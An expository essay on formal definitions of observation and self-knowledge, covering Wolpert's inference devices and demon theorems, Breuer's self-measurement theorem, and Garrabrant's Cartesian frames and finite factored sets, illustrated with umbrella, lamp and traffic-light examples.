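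The device's question and its answer both depend on the history of the universe, because the device is part of the universe. For example, a complete history includes what a scientist asks herself on Monday and what she answers on Tuesday.

Let Γ be any fact with at least two possible values, such as the weather. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X = x,

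Y is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ.

Wolpert calls this weak inference. Yes-or-no answers are enough because a set of them can express any other reading. In Wolpert's example, a display shows a whole number from 0 to 1,000, which is equivalent to yes-or-no answers to 1,001 questions of the form "Is it K?"

Suppose a friend phones an agent at a window and asks either "Is it raining?" or "Is it sunny?" The agent looks out and answers. Two questions and two kinds of weather give four kinds of history, and the answer is right in all of them, so the agent infers the weather. If the agent has no window and guesses, each question has some history in which the guess is wrong, so the agent doesn't infer the weather. The definition doesn't require the answer to come before or after the event, and Wolpert applies it to prediction and memory as well as observation.

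His smallest example has three histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | No | 1 |
| c | 1 | No | 2 |

To infer Γ, the device needs one setup in which it always answers "Is Γ 1?" correctly and another in which it always answers "Is Γ 2?" correctly. Setup 1 meets the first requirement, because it occurs only in history a, where Γ is 1 and the device answers "yes", and in history c, where Γ is 2 and the device answers "no". Setup 2 meets the second, because it occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1 and the device answers "no". So the device infers Γ.

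With setup 1, the device's answer varies with Γ, as one would expect of an observation. With setup 2, the device can only output "no", which is correct because Γ is never 2 in a history with that setup.

### The two demon theorems

No device can infer its own answer. It would need a setup in which it always answers the question "Is your answer 'no'?" correctly, which means answering "yes" exactly when it answers "no". This is impossible because every setup occurs in at least one history, and either answer would be wrong in that history.

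Wolpert calls this the first demon theorem, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intellect that knows every force and position in nature and can calculate the whole future. In a clockwork universe, someone could work backwards from the state at noon to what the demon was thinking at eleven. Someone then asks the demon at ten whether the noon state will follow from its thinking "no" at eleven. If the demon answers by thinking "yes" at eleven, the correct answer is "no", and if it thinks "no", the correct answer is "yes". A second demon might answer the question, but the two demons together form a larger device with a question that it cannot answer.

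The proof uses only the definition of a device, so it doesn't depend on computing power or the laws of physics. It holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for computers more powerful than any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). Wolpert adds that it holds even if the correct answer is written into the computer's program, because the conclusion drawn from the output could still be wrong.

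The theorem applies to any fact that depends on the answer in this way, not only to trick questions. Suppose drivers fill the coast road whenever a forecaster says it will be empty, and stay away whenever she says it will be full. Either forecast will be wrong, even if she understands the drivers perfectly and knows that it will be. Forecasts can sometimes allow for their own effects, though. If a forecast of a full road puts off only a few drivers, the road still fills and the forecast is correct. Wolpert criticises an earlier author who claimed that forecasts can never do this.

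Partition knowledge has no such limit. If the agent's local state includes its answer, the agent knows what it answered, although it cannot infer this in Wolpert's sense. People can report their earlier answers. Wolpert allows for this because he treats a computer at two different times as two devices, and one device may infer another's answer.

By the second demon theorem, two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if their setups are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices "distinguishable", a term unrelated to distinguishable states in control theory.

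To see why, suppose Alice and Bob could. Alice would have a setup for "Is Bob's answer 'yes'?", in which her answer always matches his. Bob would have a setup for "Is Alice's answer 'no'?", in which his answer is always the opposite of hers. Because the setups are independent, some history contains both, and in that history their answers would have to both match and differ. Their choice of coats failed for the same reason.

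Without independence, Alice and Bob can both succeed. Suppose someone always asks them the same question, either "Is the other's answer 'yes'?" or "Is the other's answer 'no'?" They are both right if they give matching answers to the "yes" question and opposite answers to the "no" question.

Wolpert also states that three devices can infer one another in a ring even if any two of them have independent setups. For example, suppose Alice is asked about Bob's answer, Bob about Carol's and Carol about Alice's. Each question is either "Is it yes?" or "Is it no?", and either two of them or none are asked "Is it no?" Alice and Bob can still be asked any combination of questions, because Carol's question can be chosen to bring the number of "no" questions to zero or two. All three can then answer correctly. If just one of them could be asked "Is it no?", following the answers once round the ring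 would turn a "yes" into a "no", so they could not all be right.

Wolpert defines a universal device to test whether any device could observe the whole universe. A universal device can infer every fact on a given list and emulate every other device, meaning it can fix the other device's setup and infer its answer at the same time. No two devices can emulate each other, even if their setups aren't independent, so at most one device can be universal. A computer at a later time is a copy of the earlier one, and a device can emulate its own copy only if it has infinitely many setups. A finite computer therefore can't be universal if the devices it has to emulate include its own later copy.

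All these results concern guaranteed correctness. For devices that are only usually right, Wolpert derives a separate bound on their joint accuracy.

### Breuer's theorem

Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) establishes a different limit, that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This limit doesn't require the observer to answer questions, and it holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random.

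In the classical argument, each state of the whole system is a pair (m, r), where m is the observer's own state and r is the state of everything else. All the information the observer has now is in m. If (m, r) and (m, r′) are two different possible states of the whole, the observer is in the same state in both, so it cannot tell them apart.

For example, suppose the observer is a memory that reads "on" or "off", and the rest of the world is a lamp. The whole system has four states, but the observer has only two. When the memory reads "on", the lamp may be on or off, so the observer cannot tell whether its memory is accurate. An outsider who sees both the memory and the lamp could tell. The observer could check the lamp again, but the result would again be only a state of the memory. Breuer derives a related result in quantum physics, that an observer cannot measure the EPR correlations between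 itself and an outside system. These correlations between separate quantum systems are stronger than classical physics allows.

The argument assumes first that the observer's information depends only on its own state. Mayburov (2004) describes the classical case this way in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, where the observer's view of the whole depends only on the coordinates inside the observer. The argument also assumes that some state of the observer can occur with more than one state of everything else. This is usually safe because the observer is only a part of the whole but has to describe both itself and the rest, as Mayburov (2012) points out in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*.

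An observer can distinguish every state of the whole exactly when its own state determines the state of everything else. This is possible even for an observer smaller than the whole. For example, if a law of nature made the memory always match the lamp, the whole system would have only two possible states, and the observer could distinguish them.

The theorem also applies only to present states. In the swap that Gonda and colleagues describe, the observer ends up with a perfect record of the object's earlier state. But the observer's own earlier state has moved to the object, so the observer still has no record of the whole.

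Other arguments against self-observation depend on physics. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) assumes that an observer has to disturb the part of itself that it measures. The paper acknowledges that in classical physics this disturbance could in principle be arbitrarily small, for example if the observer is a very light pendulum coupled to a very heavy one. Relational quantum mechanics, in which a system has a state only relative to another system, also holds that a system cannot measure itself. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) takes this as an assumption, because other researchers have disputed whether the theorems cited to support it apply to self-measurement.

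Breuer's theorem allows an observer to distinguish its own states, since this only requires the states to differ, as a memory that reads "on" differs from one that reads "off". Wolpert's first theorem also concerns a device's own state. It shows that the device cannot infer its own answer, which is part of that state. The two results are compatible because being in different states is much easier than correctly answering which state one is in.

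### Does a rock know that it is in sunlight?

Breuer's argument uses partition knowledge, since the states with the same m form a cell. Wolpert has two objections to treating partition knowledge as an account of what an agent knows.

The first is to what logicians call logical omniscience, the property by which the scientist with the encrypted video counts as knowing about the fallen tree. Suppose someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. A number has only one set of prime factors, so they are the same in every world the agent considers possible. By the partition definition, the agent therefore knows the two primes, even if it could not find them in a lifetime.

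Wolpert's other objection is that a rock on the moon would count as "knowing" whether it is in sunlight. The rock is warm in sunlight and cold in the dark, so it "knows" this if its temperature is its local state. Wolpert considers this a defect because a rock cannot answer questions.

Fagin and colleagues can accept both conclusions, because the knowledge they ascribe from outside isn't a model of reasoning. Saying that the rock knows it is in sunlight means only that its temperature rules out darkness. An astronaut with a thermometer could use that information. This is a good defence of partition knowledge as a measure of the information in a system, but an agent deciding how to act needs information that it can use itself.

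Wolpert's own definition doesn't clearly exclude the rock either. Suppose the rock has a scratch on one side, and its setup is whether the scratch faces up or down. When the scratch faces up, warm counts as "yes" and cold as "no". When it faces down, the answers are reversed. The rock's temperature then gives the correct answer to "Are you in sunlight?" when the scratch faces up and to "Are you in the dark?" when it faces down, so by this definition the rock infers whether it is in sunlight.

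Nobody would normally call these answers, but the definition requires only two suitable functions of the history. Wolpert also cannot exclude the rock for lacking a mind, since one of his own examples of an observer consists entirely of inanimate hardware. In the same paper, he explains the meaning of a device's output in terms of what an external scientist could infer from it. So his theory also needs an outsider to judge what counts as a question and an answer.

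### Knowing less than the obvious

Weak inference can hold even if a device's answers only ever rule out values. Wolpert therefore adds conditions to define "physical knowledge". Let W be a set of histories, such as all those in which the temperature is ten degrees. A device knows over W that Γ has the value γ if it infers Γ and, within W, its setup for γ gives "yes" and its setups for all other values give "no".

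This avoids logical omniscience. Take a thermometer that can test only whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees. At ten degrees, it outputs "yes" and has physical knowledge that the temperature is ten degrees. But it doesn't have physical knowledge that the temperature is above freezing. It outputs "no" at both five degrees and minus five, so it has no setup that always gives the right answer to "Is the temperature above freezing?"

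But anyone who saw the reading would immediately conclude that the temperature was above freezing. The thermometer lacks this knowledge because it would fail in other situations, not because the conclusion is hard to reach. Physical knowledge is therefore no better than partition knowledge as a model of how much an agent can work out. A device can even know that it is raining and windy without knowing that it is raining. An alarm that tests for both together stays silent on calm, wet days and on dry days, so its silence doesn't show whether it is raining.

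Wolpert acknowledges that this differs from the ordinary meaning of "know". He suggests a weaker definition that requires every "yes" to be correct but allows some wrong "no" answers outside W.

### Right by accident

Weak inference also counts some devices as successful that observe nothing. Suppose a traffic light may be red, amber or green, and a box beside it says "no" in every history except one, in which the light happens to be red. Suppose too that the box has a different setup in every history. It can then pass the test as follows:

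| Question | Setup taken from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it red? | The one history in which the box says "yes" | Yes |
| Is it amber? | A history in which the light is green | No |
| Is it green? | A history in which the light is amber | No |

All three answers are correct, so the box infers the colour of the light, although its answer is "no" in almost every history where the light is red. Wolpert uses this construction to prove that for any fact with three or more values, some device infers it, provided the histories are countable. He accepts that a device may get credit for being right by accident.

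Wolpert's definition of physical knowledge doesn't exclude the box. If the light is red in at least one other history, the box's setup in that history can serve for both "Is it amber?" and "Is it green?", because its answer, "no", is correct for both. The box then counts as knowing that the light is red over the set of all histories in which it is red.

Wolpert's definition of inference also covers control. Someone with her hand on a light switch can always answer "Is it on?" or "Is it off?" correctly by first turning the lamp on or off. She therefore infers the state of the lamp, just as a visitor does who walks in and looks. If W includes histories in which she turns the lamp on and others in which she turns it off, she has physical knowledge over W both that it is on and that it is off. Wolpert allows this contradiction so that his theory can cover control. It disappears if the lamp is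 in the same state throughout W.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, sets a stricter standard, requiring an observer that is ready to test for a property to give the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. Otherwise, he argues, an observer stuck at "yes" might count as perfect in half of all cases without observing anything. The box by the traffic light doesn't meet this standard because each of its setups works for only one colour. The visitor meets it, but the woman at the switch doesn't if she turns the lamp on and then says "yes", because she would say the same whether she had found it on or off.

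Even so, Aerts proves by a similar self-referential argument that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, so the impossibility doesn't depend on Wolpert's lenient definition. The leniency strengthens his demon theorems, since a device that cannot infer a fact must also fail any stricter test that requires inferring it. His positive results are weaker because a device that infers a fact under his definition may have observed it, caused it or been right by luck.

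## Is observing the ability to act one way if something is true and another way if not?

By Wolpert's definition, the woman at the light switch infers whether the lamp is on, because she can always make it match her answer. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames does not count this as observing. It says that an agent observes an event if, given any two of its options, the agent can follow one when the event holds and the other when it doesn't. This is conditioning, the third sense of "observe". A short proof shows that no agent can observe, in this sense, anything its own choice affects.

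### A table of options

A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world a·e that results when the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e. It amounts to a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and possible worlds as entries. Mathematicians already studied such tables under the name of Chu spaces, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. For the agent at the window, the rows are the four umbrella policies:

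| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | *ur* | *us* |
| Never carry | *nr* | *ns* |
| Carry only in rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| Carry only in sun | *nr* | *us* |

The rows are the options the agent can freely choose between, which can be single acts or, as here, whole policies. The columns are whatever else is needed to determine which world results. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Newcomb's problem, with rows for taking one box and taking both, and columns for whether the closed box contains the money. This layout assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the contents. A modeller could instead use a single column for a predictor who is always right. The closed box would then contain the money if the agent took only that box, and be empty if the agent took both.

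Two tables are equivalent if removing all duplicate rows and columns leaves them identical except for the names of the options. If the worlds that two options lead to match in every column, having both options gives an agent no more choice than having one.

The theory doesn't specify which table is right for a given person or machine. As with Emmy, the modeller still has to decide where the agent ends and how finely to describe the world. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, describes it as a way of thinking about agency.

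### Combining two options

An event S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a such that, for every environment option e,

a·e = a₀·e if a·e is in S, and
a·e = a₁·e if a·e is not in S.

Option a means "a₀ if S is true, otherwise a₁". The test for S uses the world that option a itself leads to, which matters when the agent's choice can affect S.

For the agent at the window, there are sixteen ways to combine two options according to the weather:

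| Option to match in rain | Always carry in sun | Never carry in sun | Only-in-rain policy in sun | Only-in-sun policy in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Always carry | Only in rain | Only in rain | Always carry |
| Never carry | Only in sun | Never carry | Never carry | Only in sun |
| Carry only in rain | Always carry | Only in rain | Only in rain | Always carry |
| Carry only in sun | Only in sun | Never carry | Never carry | Only in sun |

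For example, an agent that follows "carry only in rain" when it rains and "carry only in sun" when it is sunny always carries its umbrella. Each of the sixteen ways to combine two options like this gives one of the agent's four options, so rain is observable.

Bricking up the window removes the two conditional rows. The agent would need a row with *ur* and *ns* to match "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun, but neither remaining row has both, so rain is no longer observable. Restoring only one of the conditional rows wouldn't help, because some combination of options would still require the other.

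An agent's acts can vary with the weather even though the weather isn't observable. Suppose someone indoors sets an automatic awning that has one setting to open it only in rain and another to open it only in sun. For the weather to be observable, the awning would also need a setting that matches the rain setting in rain and the sun setting in sun. That setting would keep the awning open in all weather, and the awning doesn't have one. If it had "always open" and "always closed" settings too, the weather would be observable to this person even if they never looked outside, because they would have the same table as the agent at the window.

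That may seem wrong, since no information about the weather reaches the person. It seems less strange if the awning's rain sensor counts as part of the agent. Either way, Garrabrant's definition is about the options an agent has, not how information reaches it.

An option also covers everything the agent does, including before it looks. Suppose the agent puts on boots or sandals at eight, sees the sky at nine, and then decides whether to take its umbrella. It has eight options, one for each combination of two kinds of footwear and four umbrella policies. Under none of them does the agent wear boots in rain and sandals in sun, so rain isn't observable. In Witsenhausen's model, the choices at eight and nine belong to two agents, and only the later one has the weather in its field. Garrabrant gets a similar result by moving the choice of footwear from the agent to the environment.

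### Why an agent can't observe what it influences

Suppose that, against the same environment option e, a₀ leads into S and a₁ leads out of it. If S were observable, the agent would have the option "a₁ if S, otherwise a₀". Consider what happens when it takes this option against e:

- If the result is in S, it must be the same as the result of a₁, which is outside S.
- If the result is outside S, it must be the same as the result of a₀, which is in S.

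Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such option exists and S isn't observable. In the table, every column must lie entirely inside an observable event or entirely outside it.

The woman at the switch can turn the lamp on or off, so a single column contains worlds where it is on and worlds where it is off. She therefore can't observe whether it is on. A visitor who can see the lamp but can't reach the switch has one column for "on" and another for "off". She can observe whether it is on as long as, for any two of her options, she can also choose to take one if the lamp is on and the other if it is off. The woman at the switch may be able to observe whether the lamp was on when she came in, since her choice doesn't affect that.

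Garrabrant's slides define control in similar terms. An agent can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside the event, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. The agent controls the event if it can do both. The agent at the window controls whether it carries an umbrella. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, because "carry only in rain" ensures a match and "carry only in sun" prevents one.

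No agent can both control and observe the same event if the table has at least one column. The row that ensures the event and the row that prevents it would put worlds inside and outside the event in the same column, which observability rules out. If an agent can ensure an event that it observes, the event is inevitable, because the row that ensures it puts a world inside the event in every column, so every column must lie entirely inside the event.

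An event is unobservable if the agent has even a slight influence over it. Suppose the agent can seed clouds, but seeding changes whether it rains only on one rare kind of day. The column for that day contains both rain and sun, so rain isn't observable, however clearly the agent sees the sky the rest of the year. The definition doesn't allow for degrees of observability, so a theory of partial observation needs something more.

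The converse of the column rule is false. An agent without a window doesn't affect the weather, so each of its columns is entirely rainy or entirely sunny. But it can't observe rain, because it lacks the options to act one way if it rains and another way if it's sunny.

### Options first or information first

The impossible option in the proof is like "carry if I don't carry" in Witsenhausen's model, where giving an agent information about its own choice makes the whole model unplayable. A Cartesian frame can't fail this way, because the modeller specifies the agent's options rather than its information, and the options determine which events are observable.

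For a single agent, the two approaches often agree. Suppose the agent in a playable intrinsic model can always choose between at least two acts, and the worlds record which one it does. Its observable events are then exactly the events in its information field:

- Any policy that is constant on the cells of the field is open to the agent. If S is in the field, using one such policy in S and another outside it gives a third policy that is also constant on the cells. S is therefore observable.
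- If S is observable, the agent can do one act in S and a different act everywhere else. This policy must be constant on each cell, so S is made up of whole cells and is in the field.

The approaches disagree if the agent has only one act. Its field may contain no information about the weather, but the weather is still observable under Garrabrant's definition. The one-option case below explains why.

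### "And", "or" and "not"

If an agent observes both S and T, it also observes "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". For "not S", it swaps the two options, since "a₀ if not S, otherwise a₁" is the same as "a₁ if S, otherwise a₀".

To observe "S or T", the agent combines options twice. Because S is observable, it has an option a₂ that is "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". Because T is observable, it also has an option a₃ that is "a₀ if T, otherwise a₂". Option a₃ matches a₀ if either event holds and a₁ if neither does. "S and T" is then observable too, because it is the same as "not (not S or not T)".

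An agent that can observe whether it is raining and whether it is windy can also observe whether it is both. But an agent that has only the alarm for rain and wind together can observe whether both are happening, not whether it is raining.

When the alarm sounds, the agent knows that it is raining, in the sense used in epistemic logic. Garrabrant's definition applies to the whole table, not to one particular world. It defines what it means to observe *whether* it is raining, with no separate definition of observing *that* it is raining.

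Like partition knowledge, the definition leaves out the effort of reasoning, so an agent that observes a thousand separate facts also observes every combination of them.

### An agent with one option observes everything

Suppose an agent's only option is to carry its umbrella. Any two options it might combine, one for rain and one for no rain, are then the same option, and the agent can carry its umbrella in both cases. Under this definition, it therefore observes rain and every other event, including tomorrow's lottery numbers.

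Adding options can take observations away and then restore them:

| Options open to the agent | Is rain observable? |
|---|---|
| Always carry | Yes |
| Always carry, never carry | No |
| Always carry, never carry, carry only in rain, carry only in sun | Yes |

More generally, an agent with at least one option observes every event exactly when its choice makes no difference to the world. If all its rows are the same, any row can serve as the combination of any two, so the agent observes every event. Conversely, if the agent observes every event, then for each world w it observes the event that contains only w. By the column rule, any column that contains w must contain nothing else. Each column therefore repeats a single world, so all the rows are the same.

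The other extreme is an agent that controls both the umbrella and the weather. Its table has a single column, containing *ur*, *us*, *nr* and *ns*. Any event that contains some of these worlds but not others would split the column, so the agent can observe only the events that contain all four worlds or none.

Garrabrant defines an agent's inputs as what it can condition its choices on. By this definition, a powerless bystander observes everything, because it has only one option and so already has every conditional policy that can be built from its options. An all-powerful agent, on the other hand, observes nothing. Garrabrant admits that these results may seem odd.

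The same oddity can affect part of a table. Garrabrant's slides extend the umbrella table with a third column, where a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. Every row has the same world in that column, so the agent can trivially condition on the meteor and counts as observing whether it strikes. The agent also loses control of its umbrella, because it can no longer guarantee that it will carry one. It can still ensure that it carries one if there is no meteor.

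Under this definition, a weather station that makes no choices observes the weather even if its gauge is broken. This doesn't matter for decisions, because information can't help an agent with only one option choose better. But it makes the definition a poor guide to what a device registers. An engineer who wants to know whether the gauge works needs a test like Kalman's, which compares the readings in different states.

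### Eight equivalent definitions

Garrabrant gives eight definitions of observation, in four pairs, and proves them equivalent. The definitions apply to partitions, so they cover questions with more than two answers, such as whether it is raining, snowing or dry.

The two simplest definitions restate the original one. Under the definition from subsets, an agent observes a partition if it observes each cell as an event. Under the conditional-policies definition, it observes the partition if, for every way of assigning an option to each cell, it has a single option that matches the assigned one in every cell. In the weather example, the sixteen possible assignments are the entries in the table of combinations. With more cells, the agent can build the option it needs from two-way choices, such as "a if it rains, otherwise b if it snows, otherwise c".

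#### Splitting the agent by a promise

The additive definition, which first appears in Garrabrant's *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), splits the agent into separate agents, one for each cell. In the umbrella example, one agent chooses what to do in rain, with a promise that it will rain. The other chooses what to do in sun, with a promise that it will be sunny:

| Option | Rain agent | Sun agent |
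|---|---|---|
| Carry | *ur* | *us* |
| Leave | *nr* | *ns* |

Garrabrant recombines them with an operation called the product. The combined agent chooses an option for each table, and the environment chooses which table to use and a column in it. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows and 1 + 1 = 2 columns, which is the table of the agent at the window. Under the additive definition, an agent observes a partition if its table is equivalent to a product of smaller tables that each contain only worlds from one cell.

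In the assuming definition, the smaller table for each cell keeps only the columns of the original table that lie entirely inside that cell. The partition is observable if the product of these smaller tables is equivalent to the original table.

The agent without a window fails this test. Keeping the rainy column gives *ur* and *nr*, and keeping the sunny column gives *us* and *ns*. The product of the two results has four rows, but the agent has only two options.

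If the agent influences the weather, the test loses columns instead. For example, if it rains exactly when the agent leaves its umbrella at home, the table has one column, containing *us* and *nr*. Because this column is neither entirely rainy nor entirely sunny, assuming rain deletes it, and so does assuming sun. The product has no columns, so it can't be equivalent to the original.

Garrabrant uses the product to prove again that an agent can't control what it observes. Suppose the agent can ensure an event it observes. If the table whose worlds all lie outside the event had a column, the environment could choose it, and then no option would bring about the event. So that table has no columns. If the agent can also prevent the event, the table whose worlds all lie inside it has no columns either, which leaves the environment with nothing to choose.

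#### Splitting the agent into a team

The multiplicative definition divides the agent into a team whose members choose together, with one member for each cell. Each member is powerless outside its own cell, meaning that if, for a given environment option, one of the member's options leads to a world outside the cell, all its other options lead to that same world.

The member that acts in rain has this table:

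| Option | It rains | Sunny, with umbrella | Sunny, without umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in rain | *ur* | *us* | *ns* |
| Leave in rain | *nr* | *us* | *ns* |

The member that acts in sun has this one:

| Option | It is sunny | Rainy, with umbrella | Rainy, without umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in sun | *us* | *ur* | *nr* |
| Leave in sun | *ns* | *ur* | *nr* |

Garrabrant combines these tables with an operation called the tensor. Each member picks an option, and the environment must respond so that both tables give the same world. If it rains, the rain member determines whether the world is *ur* or *nr*, and the sun member is in the column for whichever of these occurs. If it is sunny, their roles reverse. The environment has no other consistent response, so the team's table has two columns and four rows, and it is the same as the table for the agent at the window.

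An agent observes a partition by the multiplicative definition if its table is equivalent to the table of some such team. The constructive version specifies the team's members. Each member starts with the columns that lie entirely inside its own cell, then gets an extra column for every other world in the original table, with that world in every row. For the agent without a window, this procedure again produces a team with four options, so its two-row table fails the test.

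#### Taking control and giving it back

The last two definitions use two operations on the agent's table. Internalizing a partition moves the choice of cell from the environment to the agent, and externalizing it moves the choice from the agent to the environment. Under the constructive definition, the agent observes the partition if internalizing and then externalizing it produces a table equivalent to the original. The non-constructive definition requires only that the agent's table be equivalent to one that these operations could produce from some table.

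Internalizing the weather lets the agent at the window pick both the weather and the umbrella, so it has one column with all four worlds. Externalizing the weather takes away that control but lets the agent match its umbrella to the weather in any way it likes, which gives it back its original four options.

An agent that starts without a window also has one column with four worlds after internalizing, and four options after externalizing. It has gained two options, so the weather wasn't observable in the original table. In this theory, an agent that hands over control of something can then condition on it.

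### Gaps in the proofs

The proof that the definitions agree assumes that the set of worlds isn't empty and that the partition has finitely many cells. It therefore covers "Is it raining?" but not "What is the exact temperature?" if every real number is a possible answer. Garrabrant thinks the theory could probably be extended to infinite partitions, but doesn't extend it.

Readers found several mistakes. The multiplicative definitions differ from the others for an agent with no options, and need an exception for that case. One step in the equivalence proof works only after duplicate columns are removed. Both problems are easy to fix, and neither affects the umbrella examples.

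Garrabrant made a more serious mistake about control. He claimed that an agent free to play either of two tables controls only the events it could control in at least one of them. He treated the proof as trivial, but a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. It is like a lamp with two control panels. One panel has a button that always turns the lamp on but none that always turns it off, and the other has the reverse. Neither panel alone gives control of the lamp, but someone who can choose between the panels has it. Garrabrant deleted the claim, and nothing else seemed to depend on it.

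### Updateful and updateless observation

The definitions agree, but Garrabrant thinks they suggest different pictures of what happens when an agent observes something. He calls the additive definition "updateful". Under this definition, the rain agent is promised rain, so it resembles an agent that sees rain and then acts as if the sunny worlds didn't exist.

He calls the multiplicative definition updateless. The rain member may be in a world where it doesn't rain, but its choice makes no difference there. An agent that sees rain still takes the sunny worlds into account, but it now chooses for a version of itself that can affect only the rainy ones.

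These pictures lead to the same choices whenever the agent truly observes the weather. If what it does in rain changes nothing in sunny worlds, those worlds give it no reason to prefer one act to another, so it chooses the same act whether or not it considers them.

They can lead to different choices if what the agent would do in rain matters in sun. Suppose a neighbour likes to borrow the umbrella on rainy days, which he can do only if the agent leaves it at home. On sunny days, he gives the agent ice cream if he predicts that it would have left the umbrella for him in rain. His predictions are always right:

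| Option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Carries | Carries, no ice cream |
| Never carry | Leaves | Leaves, gets ice cream |
| Carry only in rain | Carries | Leaves, no ice cream |
| Carry only in sun | Leaves | Carries, gets ice cream |

The agent can see the sky and can choose any of the four umbrella policies. But rain isn't observable by Garrabrant's definition, because the agent's rainy-day choice affects a sunny world. To match "never carry" in rain and "always carry" in sun, the agent would have to leave the umbrella in rain and carry it in sun without getting ice cream, and no row does this. Each column is still entirely rainy or entirely sunny, so the agent has no influence over the weather.

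An updateful agent that sees rain stops considering the sunny worlds, including the ice cream it could get in them, so it takes its umbrella. An updateless agent still weighs getting wet in the rain against getting ice cream in the sun, and may leave the umbrella behind if it likes ice cream enough.

Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative definition, though it is more complex, because he thinks it works better for cases that fall just short of observation. We can sensibly describe a member of a team as having a very small effect outside its own cell. If the neighbour gave out ice cream on only one sunny day in a thousand, the updateless agent could allow for this effect and would usually carry its umbrella in rain. The updateful agent cannot account for an effect of any size there, because it has already ruled out the worlds where the effect occurs.

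Someone standing in the rain might reply that they should ignore those worlds, because it is not sunny and leaving the umbrella behind will get them wet without getting them any ice cream. Cartesian frames can't settle this dispute because they describe what an agent can do, not what it should want or choose.

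## Is observing being able to ignore the worlds where something is false?

An agent that sees rain and stops considering sunny worlds usually loses nothing, but with the ice-cream neighbour it can lose something it wants. Garrabrant's later theory, finite factored sets, uses this difference to define observation. An agent observes an event if it can safely assume the event holds. The definition is near the end of *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, which is mainly about inferring the order of events from statistics.

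### Worlds as combinations of factors

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions of that set, called factors. Each factor has at least two cells, and any choice of one cell from each factor leaves exactly one element that is in all the chosen cells. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

The four umbrella worlds have four factorizations:

- a single factor that gives each world its own cell
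- the weather, and whether the agent carries its umbrella
- the weather, and whether the umbrella matches it (carried in rain or left in sun)
- whether the agent carries its umbrella, and whether the umbrella matches the weather

In the third, for example, "sunny" and "no match" together pick out *us*. The theory treats the factors as basic and derives everything else from them, so here the umbrella is derived from the weather and the match. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, Garrabrant said he mostly thinks of factors as independent sources of randomness.

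The number of elements in the set is the product of the numbers of cells in its factors. Five is prime, so adding a fifth world, in which a meteor strikes, leaves only the factorization with a single factor. A modeller can avoid this by factoring a larger set in which several elements represent the same world. If the factors are the weather, the umbrella and the meteor, the set has eight elements, and the four in which the meteor strikes all represent one world. A set with eight elements can also be factored in far more ways, 1,681 by Garrabrant's count.

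### Histories and orthogonality

We can model the agent at the window with three factors: the weather, what the agent would do in rain (the rain choice) and what it would do in sun (the sun choice). Each factor has two cells, so there are eight elements, one for each combination of weather and policy. Rohin Shah models a wet sidewalk the same way, with factors for whether it rains, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and whether the sidewalk gets wet if it doesn't rain.

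The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which cell an element is in:

| Question | History |
|---|---|
| What is the weather? | Weather |
| What would the agent do in rain? | Rain choice |
| What is the agent's policy? | Rain choice, sun choice |
| Does the agent carry its umbrella? | Weather, rain choice, sun choice |

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. The policy is orthogonal to the weather, but whether the agent carries its umbrella is not. Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another.

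Partitions can also be orthogonal given an event. Keep only the elements in which the event holds, and find the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions:

- Within the event, these factors determine the answer to the question.
- Taking these factors from one element of the event and the remaining factors from another always gives an element of the event.

For example, given that it is sunny, whether the agent carries its umbrella depends only on the sun choice, so that choice is its whole history.

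The second condition matters when an event links factors that were separate. Suppose an agent has no window, so the only factors are the weather and the umbrella, and someone learns that the two match. The remaining worlds are *ur* and *ns*. Taking the weather from *ur* and the umbrella from *ns* gives *nr*, which isn't one of them. The histories of the weather and the umbrella therefore each grow to include both factors. The two were orthogonal at first, but they are not orthogonal given a match, because anyone who knows that they match can infer the weather from the umbrella.

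### Permission to assume

Let A be a partition of the elements by what the agent chooses, and W a partition by the features of the world that the agent cares about. Garrabrant defines A as observing an event E with respect to W if:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E is false.

The choice can't affect whether E is true, and it makes no difference when E is false. E doesn't have to be true. For example, someone writing instructions headed "In case of fire" can assume that there is a fire, because the instructions don't affect whether there is one and nobody follows them if there isn't.

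A short calculation shows why the assumption is safe. Suppose the agent's beliefs treat the factors as independent, E has some chance of being true, and the value of an outcome depends only on W. The expected value of an option a is

P(E) · V(a, E) + P(not E) · V(not E),

where V(a, E) is the average value of taking a when E holds, and V(not E) is the average value when E fails. By the first condition, P(E) is the same for every option. By the second, so is V(not E). The best option overall is therefore the best option if E holds.

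For example, suppose it rains on 30% of days. Carrying an umbrella gains 10 points in rain and loses 5 points in sun, and leaving it at home scores zero in either case. An agent without a window can't affect the weather, so it meets the first condition for observing rain. It fails the second, because its choice still matters in sun. If it assumed rain, it would carry the umbrella and average 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points, which is worse than the zero it would get by leaving the umbrella at home.

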